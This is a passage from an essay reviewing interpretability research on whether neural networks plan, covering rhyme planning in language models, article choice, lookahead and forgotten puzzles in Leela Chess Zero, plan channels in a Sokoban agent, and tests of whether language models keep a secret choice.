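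The test could have missed a small advantage from better preparation, because Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model strongly toward the new rhyme when it completed the two lines. The larger models showed signs of such an advantage. Hanna and Ameisen also found features that promote a particular word shortly before the end of a line, such as "night" in "in the night". They steered models toward such words in ordinary stories, and some outputs adapted the phrase, as in "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted the words before it. These features may be the beginnings of a plan for a short phrase.

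*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Nainani and colleagues, uses a stricter test. It counts a feature as planning only if the feature stands for a later word and suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word in between and removes the later word from the output. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no set of features passed the test. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the very end, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab".

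The same model did pass the test on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature that promoted "1" was already active when the model reached the word "sorted". When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of adding a comma, so it never wrote the "1" and the program failed. The researchers found planning in some tasks and improvisation in similar ones, and sometimes both within one program. So a failure to plan couplets doesn't show that a model can't plan.

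### Why the conclusions differ

| Study | Models | Where a change redirected the ending | Did the rest of the line prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Line break, about half the time | Not measured separately |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Last word of the first line; line break mainly in two Gemma models | Yes, more than chance |
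| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3 | Last word in most models; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3 | End of the first line, in the larger models | Very little |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Just before the rhyme word | No |
| Jacopin | Four small models | Just before the rhyme word | No sign of it |

Much of the dispute over whether planning is universal comes from differences in what each group counts as planning. Maar and colleagues require only that changing the end of the first line changes the rhyme and that the line as a whole favours the rhyme more than chance would. Ma and Rui reserve their strictest term for a place where copied activations control the rhyme. Nainani and colleagues require a single cluster of features to control the next word, the middle and the ending. A model could easily meet the first definition but not the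 last, for instance if it drew on the sound of "wing" a little at every step and never represented a particular ending.

The groups also look for different targets. Lindsey and colleagues found representations of specific words in Claude. Maar and colleagues mostly steered toward a group of rhyming words, and the effect was much weaker when they tried to steer toward one word over another, as with "light" and "night". The steering then changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. So if the smaller open models aim at anything when they write a couplet, it is probably a sound. Whether they aim at all depends on what happens in the middle of the line, where the evidence conflicts. The case is stronger for Gemma3 27B, since it uses the line break and its lines favour their rhymes. Researchers have traced the path from a particular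 ending to a particular earlier word only in Claude.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

A model can prepare for the end of a couplet in many ways, so its preparation is hard to measure. Grammar is a simpler test, because the article before "accountant" is either right or wrong.

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All the models did well when the answer called for "a", the more common article. When it called for "an", the two smallest models always got it wrong, and only models with at least 14 billion parameters got it right more than 80 per cent of the time. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and led to features that promote "an". When the researchers switched the "accountant" features off, the model made more mistakes with "an". When they increased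 the features to five times their normal strength in cases where a model had failed, the models did much better, even those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs to know the noun only when the default is wrong.

When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the "accountant" features while holding all the model's other features fixed, most of the effect on "an" disappeared, so it must pass through later features. This counts against a shortcut in which the direction for "accountant" happens to resemble the one for "an" and so promotes it directly. The larger models showed a parallel result with verbs. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they correctly wrote "is" before "1", and features for the number 1 helped them do so. The idea that a model treats "an accountant" as one long word can't explain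 this result, because "is 1 dog" is unlikely to be a single word.

Planning of this kind seems to depend heavily on the task. The models did worse with the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and interventions had little effect. They did better with Chinese measure words, which come between a number and a noun and depend on the noun. Replacing the features for one noun with those for another changed the measure word to match the new noun in up to 52 per cent of cases, though Hanna and Ameisen tested only ten sentences. They think models learn to plan for each kind of case separately, starting with those that most improve their predictions.

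Maar and colleagues found that all 23 of their models shifted between "a" and "an" when steered toward a noun that needed the other article. For example, at the end of a question whose answer is "an eye", they steered the model toward "heart". They derived the steering direction from whole questions, so it might have carried a preference for "a" as well as for "heart". The result is therefore weaker evidence about the noun's role than Hanna and Ameisen's control.

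These experiments provide the clearest cases of backward planning in open models, but the later word is only one step away, and the model chooses between only two options. If this is aiming, a model can aim at a noun even if it can't aim at the end of a line.

### Could a forecaster do the same?

A good enough detective could imitate backward planning, even though it looks like the shopper's walk to the dairy shelf. If he works out that the shopper is making an omelette, he will expect eggs, butter and perhaps chives, and list them before the shopper reaches for any of them. His guess about the meal shapes his predictions of the ingredients, although he doesn't want an omelette himself.

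A model that predicts human verse is in a similar position. If it predicts that the poet will probably end the line on "rabbit", it should give a higher probability to a comparison earlier in the line, because comparisons are an easy way to bring in animals. Training a model only to predict couplets would therefore favor features that link "rabbit" to "like", and these features would behave as the experiments show.

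This objection is hard to dismiss for models trained only on prediction. Maar and colleagues tested such models alongside versions later trained to follow instructions. Instruction training generally improved rhyming and strengthened the signs of planning, but those signs were already present in the models trained only on prediction. Nainani and colleagues likewise concluded that instruction training refined the planning in Gemma-2-2B rather than creating it. If a state's function depends on why training kept it, then the function of the planning states in the original models was to help with prediction.

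But a forecast is normally about something that exists apart from it. The detective can be wrong about the omelette, since the shopper may be making a cake. When Claude writes its own second line, no poet has already chosen an ending that its "rabbit" features could fail to match. Claude might instead be forecasting how a typical couplet would continue, but then its ending should be a typical one, and the injection experiment suggests that it isn't always. A first line ending in "light" gives no reason to expect the second to end in "green", yet Claude wrote toward "green" when researchers injected it. This is only some evidence of an aim, because a false note slipped into the detective's pocket would also make him predict badly, and a strong enough injection may override whatever the model would otherwise do.

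Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why further training could matter. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs does have to, which gives it more reason to plan. It also learns from the results of what it writes. If this is right, the same "rabbit" feature might begin as part of a forecast and come to work as an aim, and an attribution graph of a single couplet would not show which it had become.

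### When the plan and the text disagree

A mistake is what distinguishes the shopper from the detective, so the most relevant experiments introduce one into a model's output. Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article or verb and let the model continue, to check whether the smaller models failed at grammar because they couldn't work out the answer.

With jobs and objects, the best models still produced the expected noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time, resulting in phrases such as "a accountant". With numbers, the smaller models wrote the right number whatever verb came before it, resulting in phrases like "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were much more likely to change the number to match the verb. If the researchers wrote "is" where the answer called for "are", these models tended to write "1", although more than one animal was left.

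A person who had said "there is" by mistake would probably start again or put up with the bad grammar. She wouldn't change her mind about how many dogs there were. The larger models changed the number they were about to give so that it fit the verb they had already written, as one revises a forecast to fit the facts. In this task, their representation of the number seems closer to a forecast than to an aim. But these models may also aim at both a correct answer and a grammatical sentence, and put grammar first when the two conflict. An experiment that allows only a correct answer or a grammatical sentence can't distinguish these explanations.

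Gemma3 27B behaved differently in a similar test by Maar and colleagues. They asked how many keys were left when there had been seven and four were lost, and had the model complete "Now there". Steering the model toward "1" made it write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. This was their most successful example. Across all the questions whose answer was three, steering produced "1" only about 9 per cent of the time. When they added "is" to the text without steering, the model never wrote "1". So the verb alone did not lead the model to write "1", and steering must have changed something about the number itself.

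Gemma may not have held on to its answer. The question was still in the text, so the model could have worked out the answer again after it reached "is". The smaller Qwen models could have done the same with the dogs, and the larger ones with "accountant".

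## Does the plan decide the action? Evidence from chess and Sokoban networks

Someone can work out that cycling is the quickest way to the station and still drive. If networks can do something similar, finding a plan in one doesn't show that the plan decides what the network does. Couplets are a poor test of this because a line can end well in many ways. A chess puzzle has one right move, so researchers can check separately whether a network found it and whether the network played it. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, they can watch a plan form over several moves and then change it.

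### How a later move affects an earlier one

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero represents a move by the square the piece leaves and the target square, where it lands, and scores the move from the final activations at those two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves at the squares those moves involve. In their puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6 so that a rook can give checkmate on h4. If the guess is right, the activations at h4 should affect the choice of the knight move, although the rook hasn't moved yet.

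To find positions that call for lookahead, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. They threw out any puzzle that a much smaller Leela network could solve. Of the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 that the full network solved and in which the opponent had one obvious reply.

For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for instance by removing a pawn. They chose an alteration that made the full network less likely to play the right move but barely changed the small network's preferences, since a difference that only the stronger network detects is more likely to matter through lookahead. They then copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered position into the run on the original. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network plays it.

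Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most important of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the knight puzzle, the altered square matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones.

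One attention head in layer 12 helps to explain the shift from h4 to g6. For each position, the head computes 4,096 numbers, which set how much information each square takes from every other. Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the number that lets the first move's target square take information from the third move's. This lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

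The network also has heads that follow the moves of one type of piece. The 29 rook heads, for example, mostly attend along ranks and files. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the piece's new square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. So the network seems to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached.

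A probe predicted the third move's target square with 92 per cent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence of backward planning.

These experiments cover only puzzles that the network solves, so they show that lookahead contributes to correct choices. They don't show what happens when something else in the network favours a different move.

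### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed the network's lookahead to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Probes predicted the target squares of later moves less accurately, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than probes on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square had a large effect in some puzzles and almost none in others.

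The effect depended largely on where the pieces landed. It was strongest when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved somewhere else, as in the knight puzzle. The attention head in layer 12 responded to this arrangement both in the first three moves and later in the line. Cruz suggests that the network has learned something general that it applies at different depths, but says this could also be a kind of pattern matching and that she can't tell which from the results. Strong chess players also rely on patterns to decide which lines to look at, so the two descriptions may be compatible.

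Cruz also searched about four million puzzles for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Some 600 met this and other strict conditions. When Cruz patched the third move's square in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely. The effects are small, and the groups of puzzles contain between 36 and 111 examples, but the results suggest that lookahead along one line competes with lookahead along another.

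If so, looking ahead at first produces only a candidate move. In these positions, the network gives both candidates a substantial probability, and a rule outside the network, such as "play the most probable move", picks one.

### Forgotten puzzles

In some positions the network finds the right move and then plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, discovered this by checking which move the network would choose at each layer. They used the logit lens, which leaves out what later layers would add and sends the result to the usual output stage.

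The readings make sense as chess. When Sandmann and colleagues played the layers against each other in a tournament, playing strength rose from 351 rating points at the input to 2,268 for the full network, most steeply in the last few layers. The preferred move often changes between layers. In one puzzle that the network solves with a knight sacrifice, the preferred move is already the sacrifice at layer 6, but it becomes a queen check that loses the queen at layers 9 and 10 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The final output gives the sacrifice a probability of 87.5 per cent.

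Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right move is the network's top choice at some layer but not in its final output. They used much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give more than 50 per cent to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so that it could at least carry out the rest of the solution. They found 8,648 such puzzles, more than a third as many as the 23,601 that the network solved.

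In one of these puzzles, the right move is a rook sacrifice. It is the network's top choice from layer 4 to layer 13 and reaches 88 per cent at layer 10, but drops to 12 per cent in the final output, behind two cautious rook moves at 40 and 23 per cent. Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search, rates the sacrifice as giving an advantage of about six pawns and the cautious moves as leaving the game roughly level. In another puzzle, the difference is much smaller: a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate gets 36.0 per cent and a pawn move gets 36.1.

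The forgotten puzzles still follow a consistent pattern. 87.3 per cent of them involve a sacrifice, and the right move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3 per cent of cases the network plays a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test the simplest explanation, that the lookahead fails in these positions. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Zeroing the same single number in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on the solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, as one would expect when the right move starts with a low probability.

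A network with many layers will sometimes favour the right move at one of them by luck, because of a crude rule of thumb such as "look at checks first". The experiments show that luck can't explain the forgotten puzzles as a group, but they don't show that lookahead produced the solution in each one. Sandmann and colleagues also cut the link in layer 12 on puzzles where patching had revealed lookahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. The right move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of them. In the rest, the information may have travelled by another route, or something other than lookahead may have supported the move.

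### What pushes the solution aside

In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step. The final multi-layer perceptron, the last computation before the output stage, then ranks a different move first.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that caution was the reason. They calculated how each layer's preferred moves would change hand-written measures from an older version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

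To test whether this shift caused the forgetting, the researchers found a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and steered against it at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. They had derived the direction from ordinary positions rather than puzzles, and random directions had far less effect.

This is strong evidence that caution plays a part. The 71.7 per cent may overstate how much, though, because steering did more than release solutions that the network had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4 per cent of those that the original network had not solved at any layer. Overall, steering gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a bolder network would do better on them whether or not it had already found the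 solution. Sandmann and colleagues also don't explain how the caution works inside the network.

Leela's policy network seems to have learned a caution that helps in ordinary games and to apply it in the forgotten puzzles, where it does harm. It learns from games in which a search procedure tries out many continuations, and training pushes it to match how often the search visited each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the right move. Training on these positions would therefore have favoured the sacrifice, but they probably never came up. In the puzzles that the network solves, the last layer helps.

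### Was the lookahead an intention?

The forgotten puzzles are awkward for the view that representing a target and steering toward it is enough for intention. On this view, the network seems to intend the sacrifice, because it represents the later moves and this representation makes the sacrifice more likely, but it moves a rook to safety instead.

A defender could point out that people often fail to do what they intend, but they usually fail because something gets in the way, such as a car that won't start, or because they forget or change their minds. Only the rest of Leela's process for choosing a move prevented the sacrifice, so its quiet move wasn't a failed attempt at it.

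The defender could instead say that lookahead counts as an intention only when it determines the move. Then the same computation in layer 12 would be an intention in one puzzle and not in another, depending on what the last layer did. This view is tenable, but it gives up the original claim that lookahead is enough for intention. The intention would belong to the choice as a whole, and lookahead would be one input to it.

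That is the more natural description. If a company's analysts recommend buying a competitor and the board turns them down, the company considered the purchase but never intended it. The recommendation may have been detailed, correct and influential, but it didn't settle what the company would do. In Malle and Knobe's terms, it was an input to reasoning, like a desire, rather than the result.

The result doesn't undermine most of the earlier evidence. In the solved puzzles, patching shows that lookahead helps to produce the move. The result is also less of a problem for Dennett, whose intentional stance doesn't depend on finding an internal plan. Whatever the middle layers contain, an opponent who assumes that Leela wants to win and is wary of risk will predict its quiet moves better than one who assumes only that it wants to win.

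### Is this weakness of will?

A weak-willed person does something other than what she still judges best. For example, she may be quite sure that she should go to the dentist but stay at home anyway. Leela's forgotten puzzles look similar at first, because the network contains a good case for the sacrifice but plays a safer move.

The most striking evidence for the comparison comes from Leela's value head, a second output that estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Sandmann and colleagues used it to evaluate the positions after the right move and after the move the network had preferred. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it estimated a better chance of winning after the right move, so the network had preferred a move that its own value head rated lower.

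However, the value head made these estimates after each move had been played, whereas weakness of will depends on the network's estimate while it was choosing. In the puzzle with the rook sacrifice, the value head gave the original position a 4.5 per cent chance of winning and a 72.4 per cent chance of losing, but gave the position after the sacrifice a 97.9 per cent chance of winning. In the puzzle where a queen sacrifice forces checkmate, it gave the original position an 81.1 per cent chance of losing.

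It was Leela's turn in both positions, so if it had concluded that the sacrifice wins, it should have rated them as winning. The woman who avoids the dentist still thinks that she should go, but Leela's final activations in these two puzzles don't seem to contain the judgement that the sacrifice is best. The network is more like a player who recognises a good sacrifice only after someone else has played it.

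Two examples can't settle the matter for 8,648 puzzles. Researchers could learn more by reading the value head at each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did for the policy. If the value estimate were winning in the middle layers but losing in the last, the network would have reached a correct judgement and then lost it before the output. If the final estimate were usually a winning one, the comparison with weakness of will would be much stronger.

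A slip of habit is a closer match. Suppose a man who has just moved house is driving home from work and takes the turning to his old street. Leela's caution is like his habit, which served him well for years but misleads him in a situation it doesn't fit. His turn is a slip, though, because he had already decided to go to his new house. He still intends to go there, and he will turn round when he notices. Leela's policy network has made no earlier decision that its quiet move could go against, and it never processes the same position a second time. To slip in this sense, a network would need a plan that it formed before the present move and still had afterwards.

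### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid of walls and floor until each box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned Sokoban from rewards, without a built-in simulator for trying out moves. The network is recurrent, which means it carries a set of activations, called the hidden state, from one step of the game to the next. Before each action, it runs its three layers three times, and Bush and colleagues call each run a tick.

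Their definition of planning requires more than lookahead. An agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

For each square of the board, their probes predicted whether the player would step onto it again and, if so, from which direction. They also predicted whether a box would leave the square and, if so, which way the player would push it. The probes did far better on the hidden state than similar probes did on the board itself, so the network had worked out much of this information. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly join up into routes for the player and paths from boxes to targets.

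Because the hidden state changes with every tick, Bush and colleagues could watch these routes develop. The network extended several paths at once, some forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. In one example, it planned an obvious route for a box, found it blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, though Bush and colleagues present them as qualitative evidence.

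The network also used extra time to improve its plans. When the player was forced to stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate over the 15 additional ticks. Extra time began to help the network solve more levels at about the point in training when its plans became readable.

To test whether the plan guides the player, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. They then changed the network's activations, adding a probe's direction for "never" at the squares on the short route and its direction for the long route's first step at the square where that route began. They targeted the player's path in some levels and a box's path in others. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

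| Layer changed | Player took the long route | Same, with random directions | Box went the long way | Same, with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely between sets, but the gaps were large at almost every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. After the intervention, arrows appeared on squares of the long route that the researchers hadn't touched. The network had apparently built a new plan around the change, as people do when they learn that a road is closed.

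### How the network extends and prunes a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed the internals of a network with the same design to find out how it does this. They could read the plan from the hidden state without probes. The hidden state consists of channels, each with one number for every square of the board. Many of these, which they call path channels, represent a direction. For example, a high number on a square in a "box down" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it down. Changing the path channels for boxes made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, 86.3 per cent of the time.

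When the network receives the board, it starts its plan at the ends of the paths by activating path channels on a few squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets. Small patterns of weights then copy the activation to the next square in the same direction, so a "right" on one square produces a "right" on the square beside it. Some patterns extend a path forward from a box and others extend one backward from a target. Weaker patterns let a path turn a corner, so paths turn mostly when they can't go straight.

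Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights that extend a planned path also pass these values back along it, erasing the last few steps of a route that has hit a wall. Another route can then grow in its place.

If two routes for a box begin on the same square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other, and soon only the slightly stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this in a level with two equally good routes. One route normally faded within a couple of steps, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the two channels. Shorter routes tend to be selected because they connect box and target sooner, and the researchers could use this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

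The Sokoban network comes closest of these networks to settling on an option. The winning route shapes the plan at the next tick, while the losing one disappears from it. In Claude's couplet, "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and nobody has found a step that removes one of them. In Leela, the competition between moves can run until the final layer, after the lookahead is finished, and the outcome never feeds back to correct the lookahead.

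The plan also has a short route to the action. One group of channels picks out the next move from the path channels at the player's square, and another spreads this move across the board for the output stage to read. When researchers changed the second group to produce a particular action, the network took that action 99.7 per cent of the time. But evidence that changing the plan changes the action does not show that the network never acts against its plan. To check this, researchers could look for the Sokoban equivalent of a forgotten puzzle, such as a step where the path channels point down but the player goes right.

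### What a carried plan adds

Leela has nothing like this hidden state. The original version receives the last seven positions as well as the current one, but these record the game, not the network's calculations. The network finds the rook move afresh after the knight sacrifice, so the two moves are separate choices, even though they look like one plan carried out in two steps. If the last layer overrode the rook move, the network would have given up its knight for nothing, and no earlier decision would count against the override.

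A chess player who forgot her plan could in principle work it out again, because the position contains everything she needs to choose the best move. The same is true of Sokoban, where the whole board is always in view. A network that could solve a level from scratch at every step would not need to remember a plan.

The Sokoban network can't do that. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 channels that don't hold the plan lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

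So the network depends on work it did earlier. This fits Bratman's point that one reason to decide early is that time to deliberate is limited. The Sokoban network has little time to compute at each step, and storing a plan lets it spread a long calculation over many steps. In earlier work that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, such a network often paused for a few steps before acting, and its plan changed fastest during the pauses.

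A stored plan also lets the network prepare for a push that it can't make yet. Sometimes two boxes have to pass through the same square at different times and in different directions. The network keeps the later push in separate long-term channels and moves it to the short-term channels once the first box has gone. The competition between directions doesn't affect the long-term channels, so the immediate push doesn't erase the later one. This is closer to a person's future-directed intention than anything researchers have found in Leela, because the network stores the later push while it does something else.

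A language model falls somewhere between the two, since it has no separate hidden state but can reach back through attention.

A network can carry a plan forward without being committed to it. The Sokoban network can revise its plan at every tick, and the evidence so far doesn't show how much it takes to change one. In the two-route experiments, Bush and colleagues added the "never" direction to the short route at every step. The agent kept to the long route while they did this, but it might have gone back to the short one if they had stopped.

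## Does the plan last and resist change?

The Sokoban network carries its plan forward in a hidden state. A language model has no such state, so researchers first have to show that its plans last at all.

Suppose Tom decides on Sunday to go running before work on Monday. If he is committed in Bratman's sense, he fits other choices around the plan, such as going to bed early and putting his shoes by the door, and he still has the plan when he wakes up. He keeps it even though the bed is warm, but drops it if he has a fever. Researchers can look for the same signs in a language model. They can test whether a target still affects the output much later and whether the model fits other choices around it. They can also test whether the model keeps to the target when the text contains a distraction, and gives it up when the text contains a good reason to.

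Most experiments so far test whether a plan lasts and whether it survives distraction. Few give the model a good reason to change its plan, which matters because a plan that nothing can change is not a commitment.

### Commitment and inertia

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton describes resolutions, which are intentions people form partly to hold out against inclinations they expect to have later. Tom expects to want to stay in bed on Monday, and his decision on Sunday to run is meant to withstand that desire. By Monday he may sincerely judge that an extra hour's sleep would do him more good than a run. Holton would still call him weak-willed if he skipped the run for that reason, because he would be revising his resolution in response to the temptation it was meant to defeat.

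Holton also distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from thinking about it. Tom can remind himself why he wanted to run, or notice how cold it is, without reopening the question of whether to run. He can reasonably have a habit of not reopening it when he is tempted, provided he reopens it when something relevant has changed.

A test of commitment needs two changes to the model's situation, one relevant to the plan and one irrelevant. A committed model would revise the plan after the relevant change and keep it after the irrelevant one. Keeping the plan in both cases would show only inertia, and abandoning it in both would suggest that the model had never settled on it.

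### How a plan outlasts the token that formed it

A transformer runs a new forward pass for every token, but it doesn't have to form a plan again each time, because attention at the new position reads results that the layers computed at earlier positions. The program that runs the model normally stores these results, called keys and values, in a cache. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes this cache as the main form of working memory inside a language model. Once Claude had represented "rabbit" at the line break, later positions could read that result without working out the rhyme again.

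The model cannot later alter what it stored at the line break, because each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. To change course, it has to make less use of the old plan at a later position. The Sokoban network, by contrast, overwrites its plan. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls the context window, the text a model can take in at once, a mainly passive, read-only buffer that the model has no explicit means to select from, sustain or transform. The claim about selection seems too strong, because attention gives some positions more weight than others, as Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

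The cache also adds no information to the text, because if the program deleted it and ran the model over the same tokens again, the same plan would come back. Shkolnikov (2026) concludes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that two conversations with identical text leave the model in the same state, so they can't contain different hidden plans. Two people, by contrast, can say the same words while planning different things.

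This doesn't mean stored activations can't carry a plan. If someone could have rerun Tom's Sunday, his brain might also have reached the same decision again. Stored activations let a plan last and let later steps use its result without reopening the question, but this kind of persistence is only inertia.

### Plans that settle as the text grows

The couplet's plan has to last only seven words. Over longer stretches, early plans may be poor guides to what a model will write. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two small open models to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another. Each model wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses, with each list starting from a different height. The researchers then tried to predict later guesses from the activations at earlier positions.

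The predictions became much worse with distance but improved as the list went on. When Yan and colleagues always predicted eight tokens ahead, or about three guesses, the share of the variation they could explain rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and close to 1 for Qwen-2.5-7B. They suggest that a prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text a model would produce, so many continuations are plausible at first and the model relies on general expectations. As the model's own text accumulates, they think, fewer continuations remain plausible and the plan stops shifting.

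In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the series. Their first numbers were often too low, and later ones moved toward the true average. When Llama continued from its own earlier numbers, its first new number was significantly closer to the true average for three of the seven averages tested, but significantly further away for two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was statistically significant.

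If this account is right, an early plan often changes just because the model has written more, which is the opposite of resisting reconsideration. The change may still be an improvement, since it brings the model closer to what the prompt asked for. But the height experiment involved no interventions, and the models always chose their most probable token. Lists written that way can fall into a repeating pattern, which would make the next numbers easy to predict even if the model had no plan.

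There is little sign of a plan for a whole answer in written-out reasoning either. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* describes probes trained to predict the length of a model's reasoning from its activations at the start. They did badly on all but two tasks, and in those two the length of the reasoning followed the length of the question, so a probe could succeed without finding a plan.

### Thinking of a number

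A direct way to test for commitment is to ask a model to choose something secretly and then question it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used the game of twenty questions. They argued that a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, narrowing the set of possible objects, without ever committing to one. If the guesser gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, whereas a player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

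*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the argument into a classroom exercise. It compares the argument to a version of twenty questions that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described, in which no one chooses the object beforehand and the questions gradually determine it.

Shkolnikov tested the claim on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. When the text instead stated that the secret choice was 8, the models assigned 8 a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Shkolnikov also let random sampling pick an option and added the result to the conversation. The models then kept to that option in about 99 per cent of cases.

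The models could evidently keep a choice once it was in the text, but they had not made one when they replied "DONE". This affects how to read *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), in which Luo, Xu and colleagues asked models to choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer questions from a second model. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which option the model had selected. In most settings, the target changed at least once in every game. GPT-4o changed its number in 43 per cent of turns and its object in 23 per cent. Turning on reasoning reduced the changes in some cases and increased them in others. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate rose from 38 to 54 per cent with numbers and fell from 38 to 27 per cent with objects.

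Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal goal. Shkolnikov replies that their question shows what the model favours after reading it, so the model need not have had an earlier goal to drift from. When Shkolnikov placed a choice in the conversation, the drift fell to almost zero. The better conclusion is that the models never formed a commitment, rather than that they formed one and failed to keep it.

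In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. They then asked about a single number, such as "Is it 4?", in 200 separate conversations for each number. A model that had a number in mind and answered truthfully would say yes to that number and no to the others, so the rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1. Seven models always said no, for a total of 0. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 0.64.

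A few totals were close to 1, but this isn't good evidence of a choice. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers and 2.18 with only three, so it often said yes to more than one number. Most of its yeses were for 7, a number people also tend to pick. When the researchers made its output less random, it said yes to 7 about 90 per cent of the time and the total was 0.985. A model that always favours 7 can pass the test without having chosen anything in the conversation.

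### Why a hidden choice is hard to keep

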